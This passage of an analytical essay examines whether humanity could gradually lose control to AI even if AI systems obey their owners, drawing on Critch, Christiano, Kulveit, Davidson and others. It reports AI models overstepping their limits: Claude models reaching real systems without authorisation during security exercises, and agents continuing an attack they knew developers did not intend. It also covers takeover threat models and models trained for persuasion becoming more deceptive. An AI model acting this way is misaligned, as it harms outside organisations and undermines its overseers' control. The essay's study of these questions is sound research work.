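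Colonists can spread only so fast, because a young colony can send few ships and many don't survive the journey. In Hanson's model, the frontier ends up moving at the highest speed at which an average colony still founds one new colony. Hanson was trying to explain why astronomers see no aliens, but Bostrom cited his paper as describing a related whimper, in which colonists burn up the universe's resources in a race.

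Hanson's result depends heavily on its assumptions. *Space races*, a paper from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, points out that Hanson's short journeys give selection many generations to work. Very long journeys would produce few generations, and other strategies might win. Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome also depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

Two of the oldest sources of the gradual-loss accounts are arguments by Hanson that don't require AI with the wrong goals, a central premise of the takeover argument. One concerns ems, which start out with human minds, and the other concerns colonists, who could be any species.

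### From Moloch to the production web

Hanson's and Bostrom's ideas reached many more readers through the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who discussed both of them in his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). Alexander took the name "Moloch" from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" and used it for competition that makes everyone give up something they value for an advantage that disappears once others do the same. He used this idea to explain how a system can keep going even if everyone in it hates it. Like Bostrom, he hoped that a friendly superintelligence might end the problem.

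In 2016 Alexander described an "ascended economy", a network of companies that runs without humans and gradually comes to disregard human values. Critch's production web is very close to this idea, as he acknowledged. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* lists the ascended economy among earlier successes in thinking about processes that don't depend on particular agents. He mentioned "Meditations on Moloch" separately because its connection to AI is less direct, and added that his description of the production web had reminded more than one colleague of Moloch.

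His list also includes research on companies that abandon safety standards to keep up in a race, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work on structural risk, and Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), about how societies get stuck with bad arrangements. Like Bostrom, Yudkowsky contributed to both lines of thought.

Critch found the sociologist Charles Perrow's ideas through another work by Dafoe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that serious accidents are a normal feature of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, a fault in one part quickly spreads to others. Critch added that tight coupling can lead to more tight coupling, because people often fix the problems it causes by adding more tight connections.

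Critch presented most of these works as related thinking, not as the origin of his idea. He also connected RAAPs to the sociological concept of a field, a social arena in which researchers explain behaviour by the surrounding structure rather than by freedom or chance. He wrote that he had learned of this concept only recently, so he may have had the main idea before then. He noted that his fastest scenario strongly resembles Philip K. Dick's short story "Autofac", in which automated factories keep using up resources after a war.

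Critch argued that AI can cause a catastrophe without an agent taking over the world. One reviewer on LessWrong wrote that this insight was "already present in Drexler's work" but that nobody had cared because Drexler's report was unreadable. The claim is partly fair, because Drexler did write about risks that arise when many services and companies interact. But he did not explain how competition would push humans out, which is the core of Critch's production web.

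Even if Drexler had the idea first, Critch may not have got it from him. Critch's list of related work doesn't include Drexler, and Critch is less likely to have borrowed from Drexler's report if hardly anyone had read it. Another reader of Critch's post agreed that some important problems don't involve agency, but thought the biggest ones do and called the post a distraction from them.

### What Kulveit and colleagues borrowed

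Kulveit and colleagues cite much of the same literature. They quote Bostrom on whimpers and Christiano on systems that expand their own influence, and they cite Alexander on groups of automated companies that become self-sufficient. They also cite a later description of the production web by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their account of how companies might stop needing people is therefore not independent of Critch's.

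But the central idea of Kulveit and colleagues, that institutions serve people because they need people, has other sources. For states, they rely on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly traced how rulers who needed money and soldiers for war had to bargain with the people who could provide them. Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens when that need disappears. They also cite research on "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens.

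Kulveit and colleagues draw on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2018) in their discussion of the economy. Korinek and Stiglitz considered whether AI could replace human workers and multiply so quickly that people could no longer afford basic necessities. They also raised the possibility that people would become too weak to defend their property rights. The paper's discussion of culture draws on Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how customs and beliefs spread and change in ways that resemble biological evolution.

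Kulveit and colleagues describe their argument as a generalisation of work on single systems, naming Korinek and Stiglitz's study and a 2023 article on "machine culture". This is good evidence that their argument didn't begin as a slower version of the takeover argument. Tilly's work contains no theory of superintelligence, and historians can test his claim about states without settling anything about AI. The earlier AI risk literature contributes more to the end of the argument, where a loss of influence becomes an existential catastrophe.

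Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2015 article by Dafoe on technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Dafoe argued that military and economic competition limits what societies can do on a large scale, even if each can ignore it for a while. Critch also cites Dafoe, so the two accounts share both Dafoe and Alexander as sources on the power of competition.

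### Warnings from before AI safety

People worried about gradually losing control to machines long before this community existed. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines". He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals or plants and that people were becoming more subservient to them every day. In his account, this could happen without machines attacking anyone, because people kept improving them.

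The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, wrote about both kinds of danger. In 1960 he warned that a machine might pursue the purpose people had given it instead of the one they really wanted, and act too quickly for them to intervene. The takeover argument has a similar premise about goals. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he had warned that an organisation that uses people as cogs is itself a kind of machine.

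The French thinker Jacques Ellul, in *The Technological Society* (1954), described a society that always adopts the most efficient method, so that the search for efficiency follows its own logic and humans adapt to it. The political theorist Langdon Winner examined such fears in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He used the term "reverse adaptation" for the way people come to adjust their goals to suit their tools.

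None of these four writers appears in Critch's post, the reference list of *Gradual Disempowerment*, or Bostrom's 2002 and 2004 papers. But there are indirect connections. Critch and the Kulveit group both cite Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which quotes Butler and Wiener. Dafoe's article belongs to a debate in which Ellul and Winner are major figures.

Bostrom's 2002 paper has an indirect link to Ellul, but it is weak evidence that Ellul influenced him. The paper mentions a *Wired* essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, but only because the controversy around the essay drew attention to some of the risks the paper discusses. Joy quotes a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who had read Ellul. Kaczynski wrote that people might drift into such dependence on machines that they would have no real choice but to accept the machines' decisions.

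The older writers show that people can come to fear gradual disempowerment without first believing in a power-seeking superintelligence, but they don't show that the fear is justified. Butler thought in 1863 that people were already becoming servants of their machines, yet most people have since become richer and gained more political rights. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Butler's machines still needed workers and AI may not.

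### The same people and the same forums

Many of the people in this story knew one another from the 1990s onwards. Hanson's upload article appeared in the magazine *Extropy*. In March 1998 he announced his colonisation paper on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technological progress. Ten days later he was debating it there with Wei Dai, a computer engineer. Dai asked whether competition might affect only the borders between regions and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last very long, but said it would take a model to find out.

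Hanson thanked Bostrom and Dai for comments on his 1998 paper, and Bostrom thanked Hanson and Dai in his 2004 paper. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano thanked Dai for sharpening an example, the difference between persuading someone and helping them work out what is true. Dai had some contact with all three stages of this history, which span two decades, but the acknowledgments don't show how much he influenced the work.

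Bostrom later founded the Future of Humanity Institute, where Hanson was a research associate. Drexler wrote his report on AI services there, and Dafoe directed its centre for AI governance. Christiano, Critch and Kulveit all later posted on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded. When Kulveit's research group announced its launch on the site in 2022, it linked to Christiano's post. Krueger worked with Critch on *ARCHES* before he worked with Kulveit on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

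These links make the accounts' agreement weaker evidence. Hanson, Bostrom and Christiano were part of one long conversation, so their shared worry does not amount to three independent conclusions. A shared forum can also overrepresent worried people, because those who think a danger is small have less reason to write about it. But Dai and Hanson's exchange shows that members of the group also tested one another's arguments, and Tilly's work on states came from outside the group.

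Citations and acknowledgements are good evidence of contact, and sometimes of borrowing. Similar wording is weaker evidence. Christiano's phrases "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang" resemble Bostrom's categories, but he doesn't cite Bostrom for them, and both could have taken the words from T. S. Eliot. A missing citation is little evidence of independence, since people forget where they learned an idea or pick it up from someone who has read the source.

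Even a complete record of who read whom would not show whether one argument logically depends on another. Bostrom wrote about flawed superintelligence and evolutionary decline in the same paper, yet the decline could happen even if nobody built a superintelligence with faulty goals. Testing whether an account needs one of the takeover argument's premises requires removing that premise and checking whether the catastrophe still follows.

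## Would AI systems that obey their owners prevent the catastrophe?

The takeover argument assumes that AI systems will have goals their owners never intended. Suppose instead that every AI system did what its owner wanted. If humanity could still lose control, the gradual-loss accounts describe an independent risk. If not, they depend on the same assumption as the takeover argument. Critch and Christiano debated this in 2021, in the comments on Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, and other researchers took it up again after *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in 2025.

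### Why an aligned company would fail its shareholders

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thought Critch's production web story described an ordinary alignment failure. In her reading, the management software didn't serve the companies' owners, so software that did would have prevented the disaster. Critch asked whether she had found a decision that software serving the owners wouldn't have made, or was inferring from the bad ending that the software didn't serve them.

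Christiano shared Kosoy's doubts. A company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as possible. But efficient production doesn't determine who gets the proceeds, and a baker who replaces her staff with machines can still spend the profits on a holiday. For Critch's story to end in extinction, shareholders have to stop receiving anything they value, even though every company's AI is trying to benefit them. If food or oxygen ran short, Christiano expected aligned systems to work as hard at securing them as at building factories. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't tell its board what was happening.

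Kosoy accepted that AI systems with different owners could produce a result that all the owners disliked, but she thought obedient systems might help with that too. Their owners could ask them to design more cooperative successors, and the systems would have a reason to become more cooperative themselves if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. She wanted more research on this but found it plausible that solving owner alignment would be enough.

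### Boards that stop checking

Critch answered with a story about an automated chief executive. At first it meets its board regularly, and the board's corrections keep it close to what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then suit the board less well, but the board fears faster rivals and tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, which antitrust law makes harder. The company ends up serving people less and less, although its AI has followed instructions throughout.

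Christiano replied that this system was clearly misaligned. It kept its owner happy with each decision while drifting ever further from what the owner really wanted, which he considered a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He took the same view of a system that behaves well only when someone can check, while understanding that its actions will lead to its owner's death.

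That judgement fits a chief executive that sees disaster coming and says nothing, like a driver who notices on the road that his brakes are failing and doesn't call his employer, who would want to know. It fits Critch's version less well, because his chief executive warns the board and the board overrules it. That is closer to a driver who explains the danger of skipping a brake inspection, then skips it because his employer tells him to. He has done what his employer wanted.

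Another participant suggested that the disagreement depended on how hard the check-ins are. If one team can do them in a couple of days, the system starts out only slightly misaligned, and competition explains why nobody corrects it. If they take a large share of the effort that training took, the system was poorly aligned from the start. Check-ins can also fail, as in Christiano's outer alignment failure story, where the machines learn to satisfy them.

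### Nearly aligned, a million times over

Critch thought Christiano was using "aligned" as a yes-or-no property. He preferred to treat it as a matter of degree, since he expected researchers to make systems more aligned but never perfectly so. He considered it unsafe to treat a number close to 1 as if it were exactly 1. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴

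or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If 0.9999 is the chance that one decision does no fatal harm, then a million independent decisions will almost certainly include a fatal one. On average, there will be 100.

This calculation assumes that nobody can recover from an error. Suppose, with invented figures, that people catch and repair 999 of every 1,000 errors. The chance that a decision does lasting harm then falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million, and the chance of getting through a million decisions safely rises to about 90%. Critch could answer that his boards give up the ability to catch and repair errors when they cancel the meetings.

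The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all the errors would come from a single shared flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of existing. The chance of no errors would then be 99.99%, but if the flaw did exist, every copy would fail, as in Christiano's correlated automation failure.

A system that is aligned well enough could also help its owners find and correct its remaining faults, and so gradually move towards full alignment. Critch doubted this would work for systems that start far from perfect. Christiano was happy to talk about degrees of alignment, but he didn't think the companies in Critch's story were even approximately aligned with their shareholders.

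Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, shares Critch's worry that rare failures can add up to a substantial risk when people use AI on a large scale. He concludes that safety requires continuous work and that verifying a property of a model cannot establish safety once and for all.

### Honest advisers and powerful governments

The researcher Carl Shulman argued that governments would step in even if companies couldn't restrain themselves. A few large countries and their allies control much of the world economy and an even larger share of the AI and computing industries. They have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that an unregulated race was likely to kill everyone, including them. These countries would be few enough to reach a deal, and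 strong enough to sacrifice a lot and still stay ahead of smaller rivals.

Shulman compared this to avoiding nuclear war, where leaders protect their own lives, rather than to climate policy, where much of the benefit goes to other people. He thought this could change if AI let tiny companies or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them. He also conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks despite good advice, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Overall, he expected that aligning AI systems with their owners reasonably well would eliminate most of the risk.

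Critch responded by estimating at least a 10% chance of a race to the bottom this century, in which two or more cultures keep reducing their control over their technology until humanity dies out without anyone intending it. He gave a unipolar takeover at most about a 3% chance. Both figures were lower than they would have been three years earlier, because computer scientists had begun to discuss such dangers more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. By 2024 his estimates were far higher, though he had defined the risks differently.

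Critch's 2021 figures show how much more he feared competition than a single takeover. They don't show how much of the danger would remain if AI systems obeyed their owners, because the 10% can include scenarios where the systems are badly aligned. Shulman himself thought a rebellion by AI systems from several companies or countries was a substantial possibility.

A commenter tested Shulman's argument with a new version of Critch's flash war. In it, military AI systems sincerely try to serve their leaders, but they are bad at bargaining and recommend automatic threats. The leaders take the advice because they have seen the systems do well at other tasks. The threats lead to a war that neither side can stop, even though no AI has disobeyed. Shulman answered that an AI powerful enough for leaders to trust it with nuclear weapons should also be able to forecast this risk. The commenter was less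 confident that leaders would recognise an incompetent adviser. Aligning a system with its owner affects what it tries to do but can't guarantee that it will succeed. But this catastrophe is sudden, so the example doesn't support a gradual route.

Advice also helps only if people are willing to take it. In the 2025 discussion, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested a "law of conservation of wisdom", by which an AI that gives unwise people what they want will not make them wise. If an official mainly wants to avoid embarrassment, the AI will help them do that well. The race will continue if half the decision makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty but the other half think this is stupid.

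Byrnes also pointed out that a person's wishes can conflict. Someone may want to live a long life and also want never to question a cherished belief. An AI that respects the belief is following that person's wishes, even if the belief turns out to be fatal, so a terrible outcome doesn't prove that an AI disobeyed. Byrnes saw merit in Christiano's view too, and didn't decide between the two views.

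### Davidson's challenge

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) accepts that economic and political pressures could make AI more dangerous, but he doesn't consider gradual disempowerment an important risk of its own. He knows of no version that avoids relying on misaligned AI, disempowers all humans instead of concentrating power in a few, and is about as plausible as power-seeking AI or an AI-assisted coup. He can imagine everyone losing power despite aligned AI, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

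Davidson's main reason is that few people would have to agree, since he expects a few dozen to control the leading governments and AI companies. Truthful AI assistants would warn them that they were about to lose everything. Because these people would deal with one another repeatedly, each could reward cooperation and punish cheating. He asks how, concretely, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose their power.

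There is a good argument that obedient AI would protect the people it obeys, but such AI offers little protection to anyone else. As *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out, an aligned AI will work towards bad outcomes if the humans who direct it have thoughtless or malicious goals.

Davidson also objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. Humans can be selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI that made better decisions might give them more control over their situation. However, *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even a single AI that cares about human welfare and has no competitors could find it rational to manage people's power to overrule it, until they had authority in name only. An AI that did this would not be obedient, even though it meant well.

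Davidson then tried to build the best case against his own view. He imagined AI systems that don't seek power but are still somewhat misaligned. About 20 companies compete to develop the leading systems. Anyone who wants to keep up has to use AI that produces a little value for its owner but diverts more than 99% of the gains to worthless aims of its own. People adopt ideologies that excuse this, and buy AI that plays down the danger. Davidson thought the story was coherent but unlikely, partly because people could have millions of AI systems research how to fix the misalignment. Those systems would help if they were well enough aligned, and if they secretly sabotaged the work, the threat would again be power-seeking AI.

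Gradual disempowerment and the takeover argument both rely on the premise that some AI systems will have goals different from ours, but gradual disempowerment doesn't need the premise that these systems will seek power. So even if aligning AI systems perfectly with their owners would prevent gradual disempowerment, that wouldn't show that the risk depends on the whole takeover argument.

Davidson also tried to construct a plausible version of the story in which researchers have solved alignment. In this version, companies know how to build truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer to be flattered. Governments buy systems that justify their policies. The companies persuade themselves that their products are honest, so eventually even their own staff get no reliable warnings. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still didn't think the risk was large.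 AI has to be truthful about things people can check, and this honesty might carry over to other subjects. Employees would also have strong reasons to want truthful systems for themselves.

### Kulveit's reply

In the discussion of Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. He said the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment require neither misalignment nor a concentration of human power if "aligned" means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. But he agreed that they do require misalignment if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection.

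Davidson welcomed the clarification but still disagreed about the risk itself. If AI met the developer-based standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

They also disagreed about whom the AI would obey. Kulveit expects institutions to build AI that serves institutional interests, even against the people officially in charge. If government AI serves the American state as an institution, officials may end up merely approving its decisions. If it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist that. He compares future leaders to the British king, who has almost no say over the taxes collected in his name. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goal of protecting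 its people.

Another commenter pointed out that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I of England fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. After revolutions in America and France, later kings had good reason to give up their remaining power. The commenter thought the closest equivalent would be AI systems violently taking over some countries and the rest surrendering. Kulveit is right that a ruler can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but this history is poor evidence that rulers lose power without a fight.

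One of Kulveit's co-authors described a loss of control that involves no disobedience. A leader might knowingly accept a deal that makes him rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI does as it pleases. If enough leaders accept, others have to do the same to compete. Davidson thought this must involve misalignment, since the leader could hand over to an AI that represented his interests. The co-author disagreed, because people often have to choose between their present and future interests and may choose the present.

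The same co-author was more worried about the "alignment tax", the performance a developer gives up to make a system aligned. If that loss is large, competition will lead companies to use AI that is badly aligned with its owners, even though researchers know how to build better-aligned AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a similar pressure on states. States that don't put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do, and this may threaten catastrophe even if AI is aligned.

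### Greenblatt on advice and delay

Ryan Greenblatt had raised a similar objection in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. If it is easy to align AI systems with their owners, he argued, people will ask AI what a proposed form of government would lead to. If the answer is that all humans will lose power, they will choose something else. The argument doesn't require people to cooperate, because leaders and shareholders who only want to keep their own power have enough reason to ask.

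Kulveit doubted that leaders have this much freedom to act, and questioned who exactly would be asking. He imagined a citizen whose AI politely confirms that humanity is losing control and that only a massive reform of government would help. The AI then declines to assist with the reform because destabilising the government is illegal, and offers mental health advice instead.

One of the paper's authors proposed a simple model of two teams, each made up of humans and their AI. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible. Team B asks for the same, but insists that its humans stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives. The author predicted that Team A would win, but its humans would no longer be in charge.

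Greenblatt replied that with aligned AI, Team B's condition would put the team at almost no disadvantage. Its AI could compete just as hard, use a tiny share of its resources to keep the humans alive, and let them decide later what to do with the rest. Team B would therefore have almost a 50% chance of winning.

If nobody has solved alignment, Team B has to spend time on it. In Greenblatt's example, its starting position is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. It spends one month on alignment, with a 50% chance of success. To win, it needs a starting lead of more than one month, which has a probability of 2/6. Its chance of winning with aligned AI is therefore

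2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

which is a third of what it would have been without the alignment problem. Greenblatt attributes this loss to failed alignment, not to gradual disempowerment. He also assumes that Team B pays the cost only once. If every new generation of AI requires another month of work, Team B falls further behind each time. Whether the alignment tax is temporary or permanent is a question of fact, and neither side had data to answer it.

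Greenblatt's optimism also requires ordinary people to have AI that represents them. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) proposes legally requiring AI developers to give outside companies deep access to their models, so that those companies can adapt the models to different users' interests. Without a measure like this, even perfectly obedient AI could obey only a few people.

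Duvenaud and his *Gradual Disempowerment* co-authors have accepted part of this argument. He writes that gradual disempowerment is "perhaps a subset or extension of the alignment problem", and agrees that AI aligned with one person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem for them. But he and his co-authors don't think personal AI representatives could necessarily solve problems that require many people to act together. One of them says the crux is whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter at the same time. AI diplomats might end an arms race, or they might compete to make threats they can't take back.

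### What depends on the word "aligned"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes misaligned AI as tending to act against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. If "misaligned" covers all of these cases, almost any catastrophe involving AI counts as misalignment, and the claim that gradual disempowerment requires misalignment becomes nearly true by definition.

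In a related criticism, Großmann argues that if people treat harm itself as evidence of misalignment, no observation could show that an aligned system had caused harm. He would judge AI as courts judge negligence, by what was knowable at the time. By that standard, an AI that had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000 would have been doing what its users wanted, even if transformers later caused great harm. This supports Critch's challenge to Kosoy, but it doesn't answer Christiano's questions about when, and through which decisions, a company trying to benefit its shareholders would stop doing so.

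| What "aligned" means | Could humans still gradually lose control? |
|---|---|
| The AI follows instructions and satisfies its owner from day to day | Critch says yes, but Christiano calls such a system misaligned |
| The AI does what its developer wants and doesn't resolve conflicts egregiously badly | Kulveit says yes, and Davidson thinks it unlikely |
| The AI serves its owner's long-term interests and gives honest warnings | Shulman and Greenblatt think it unlikely, but owners might ignore the warnings or fail to agree |
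| The AI does what humanity as a whole would want after reflection | Kulveit accepts that his argument would then fail |

Some of the dispute would disappear if everyone used the same definition. The rest is about the cost of alignment, whether leaders would act on warnings, and whether institutions would build AI that serves them at their leaders' expense. Under the two middle definitions, owner alignment removes many but not all of the ways humanity could lose control. A gradual loss is still logically possible, but only if owners make fatal choices, can't agree on limits or no longer control their own institutions. The takeover argument doesn't depend on these human failures, because it involves AI systems that can defeat people who are trying to stop them.

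### Systems that still overstep

This test assumes that AI systems obey their owners, a condition that developers have not yet met. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found that the models tended to misread or disregard evidence that the systems were real, and were willing to do harm to complete the exercise.

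In a simulation based on these incidents, the model with the worst record took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently in the real world. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions online after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access for a test.

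Anthropic investigated the four incidents and found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to avoid oversight. The incidents were failures of owner alignment, but the models showed no sign of seeking influence, so they resembled Critch's hurried chief executive more than an AI that hides its goals until it can seize power. But the exercises involved hacking and ran without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

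Großmann cites an incident in which several of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. The agents had recognised that it was outside what their developers intended, but they continued. One wrote that the task was otherwise impossible and also cited "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. If the other agents' behaviour did influence its decision, testing agents one at a time could miss part of the problem.

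## Is competition strong enough to remove human interests?

The boards in Critch's story stop checking their automated chief executives because they fear faster rivals. The threat from those rivals depends on how much a company loses by continuing to serve people. If it loses a lot, only companies that stop serving people will survive, even if every AI system obeys its owner. Owners can keep asking for what they want and stay in business if the loss is small.

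### How fast a low saver falls behind

Christiano estimated this loss in the comments on Critch's post. Suppose everyone else saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, spending the other 5% on things you care about. He wrote that your share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. He concluded that those who want only more resources do win, but extremely slowly.

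The calculation is easy to check. Assume that everyone earns the same return, so that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income its owner saves. If you save a fraction *s*, others save a fraction *S* and the economy grows *G*-fold, your share changes by a factor of

G^(s/S − 1)

With Christiano's numbers, this is 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 0.69. You would lose a little under a third of your share, which is less than he said. But the loss grows quickly if you save less:

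| You save | Share you keep | How many times richer you are |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 6,900 |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300 |
| 75% | 11% | 1,100 |
| 50% | 1% | 100 |

In the last row you are still very rich, but you have almost no say in what the economy does, which is relative disempowerment. How much influence human interests keep therefore depends on the size of the penalty for serving people. They keep most of it through enormous growth if the penalty is a few percent of income, but lose nearly all of it if the penalty is half.

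How much of your share you keep depends largely on whether the cost grows with the economy. If you start by spending half your income but never raise your spending, it soon becomes trivial next to what you earn. After the same 10,000-fold growth, you still have about 55% of your original share, rather than 1%. Christiano had something like this in mind, since he thought it would take very little to keep people safe and as well off as they are now. He could be wrong if AI makes land and energy much more expensive.

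Critch's boards make decisions slowly, which lowers the return on everything the company owns. If waiting for human approval cuts that return by a fifth, the company's share falls to about 16% over the same period, even if its owners save as much as everyone else. Christiano's example leaves out this cost, which, unlike a food bill, doesn't become trivial as the company grows.

### Methods that spread by imitation

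Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run. He expected the damage to come early, through small advantages that add up. In his example, two cultures, A and B, both have transformative AI and both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture starts to put business efficiency ahead of those values. The change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. It makes A more productive, and A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders have little power to suppress the subculture, so B lets a similar one develop to keep up. Power gradually passes to people who care little whether humanity survives, and eventually they lose control too.

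Christiano asked why the subculture would get ahead in the first place, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest in future influence. Critch replied that the easiest way for those people to gain influence might be to copy the subculture or put money into it. He added that its members would find it easier to work together because they would all want the same simple thing. Christiano accepted that the subculture would have an advantage once everyone was copying it, but he still saw no reason why it would take an early lead.

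He also doubted that companies devoted to production would cooperate so well. An American manufacturer that gives its best ideas to Chinese rivals will do worse than one that makes them pay. He asked for a concrete example of cooperation that would let such companies overwhelm the countries they came from. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained, but he didn't explain how this would harm the rest of society.

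Critch's point about copying is stronger, because methods can spread much faster than wealth accumulates. Suppose, with invented figures, that the subculture's companies make up 1% of the economy and grow 5% a year relative to the rest. They would take about 94 years to make up half of it. If instead a tenth of the remaining companies adopted the subculture's methods each year, companies using those methods would make up half the economy in less than seven years.

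But a company can copy a rival's scheduling software without also copying the rival's indifference to people. Critch's story works only if the two spread together.

### Taxes, property and war

The savings calculation assumes that people keep what they own and that nobody gives them more. Christiano pointed out that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than low savers lose through competition. In his example, your share shrinks by less than 3% each time the economy doubles, so a transfer worth about 3% of your wealth at each doubling would cancel the loss. If you saved only 50%, the transfer would need to be about 41%. Countries with low taxes might grow faster and gain influence over the rest, but Christiano expected this shift to be even slower, and small compared with what countries take from one another in war.

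A declining share is worth having only if someone protects it, which is why the fate of Bostrom's "hobbyists" depended on property rights.

A country with a slightly weaker army than its rival may also lose everything in a war, whereas a shop with slightly higher costs than its neighbour makes only a bit less money. Critch's premise is therefore easier to defend for armies than for most companies. Christiano thought competition would do the most obvious harm through insecure property or war between blocs with different savings rates. He wanted more thought about the treaties that humans, or AI systems acting for them, would make to prevent this.

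### Companies and countries that lag and survive

In practice, competition often lets inefficient organisations survive. A family restaurant with loyal regulars can stay open for decades while a chain sells cheaper food nearby. A water company with a local monopoly can't lose customers to a rival. North Korea has been much poorer than South Korea for decades, and the same family still rules it. If organisations as inefficient as these can survive, one that spends a little on human interests may survive too.

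Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* allows for this objection. It mentions policy research which found that competition over safety standards has sometimes produced races to the top or the middle, and that industries are likely to differ.

However, AI might remove some of the slack. Inefficient companies survive partly because good managers are scarce and their methods are hard to copy, but good management software might be plentiful and easy to copy. Slack also benefits whoever controls the organisation, and they may not use it to help anyone else. The survival of North Korea's government has done little for most North Koreans. A company protected from competition could keep its human staff, or it could spend the money on its executives. The objection is a good reason to reject the claim that competition must eliminate human interests,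 but it doesn't show that anyone will use the slack to preserve them.

### Models that compete for an audience

Experiments can show which way competition pushes today's AI systems. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles, with 1,024 items of each kind for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each text, and El and Zou trained the models on the winning versions. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each text.

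The table gives the results of the second version. A trained model that was no better than its untrained version would win 50% of contests against it. The last two columns give the share of texts that another model, GPT-4o, flagged as misrepresenting the product (for sales) or containing disinformation (for the other two tasks).

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Flagged before | Flagged after |
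|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and both increased. The models became less honest in most cases despite instructions to stay truthful. But most of the changes are small in absolute terms, and Llama's social media posts improved. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more contests, so deception doesn't always explain success. The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is because its figures for sales and elections combine results from different models or training methods.

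When El and Zou asked real people to compare the sales pitches, participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to simulated shoppers. But neither audience faced the consequences of its choice. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A real customer who received a plastic case could return it, leave a bad review and avoid the seller in future. A simulated audience that chooses once can't do any of this, so the experiment shows how strongly competition rewards deception before these penalties apply.

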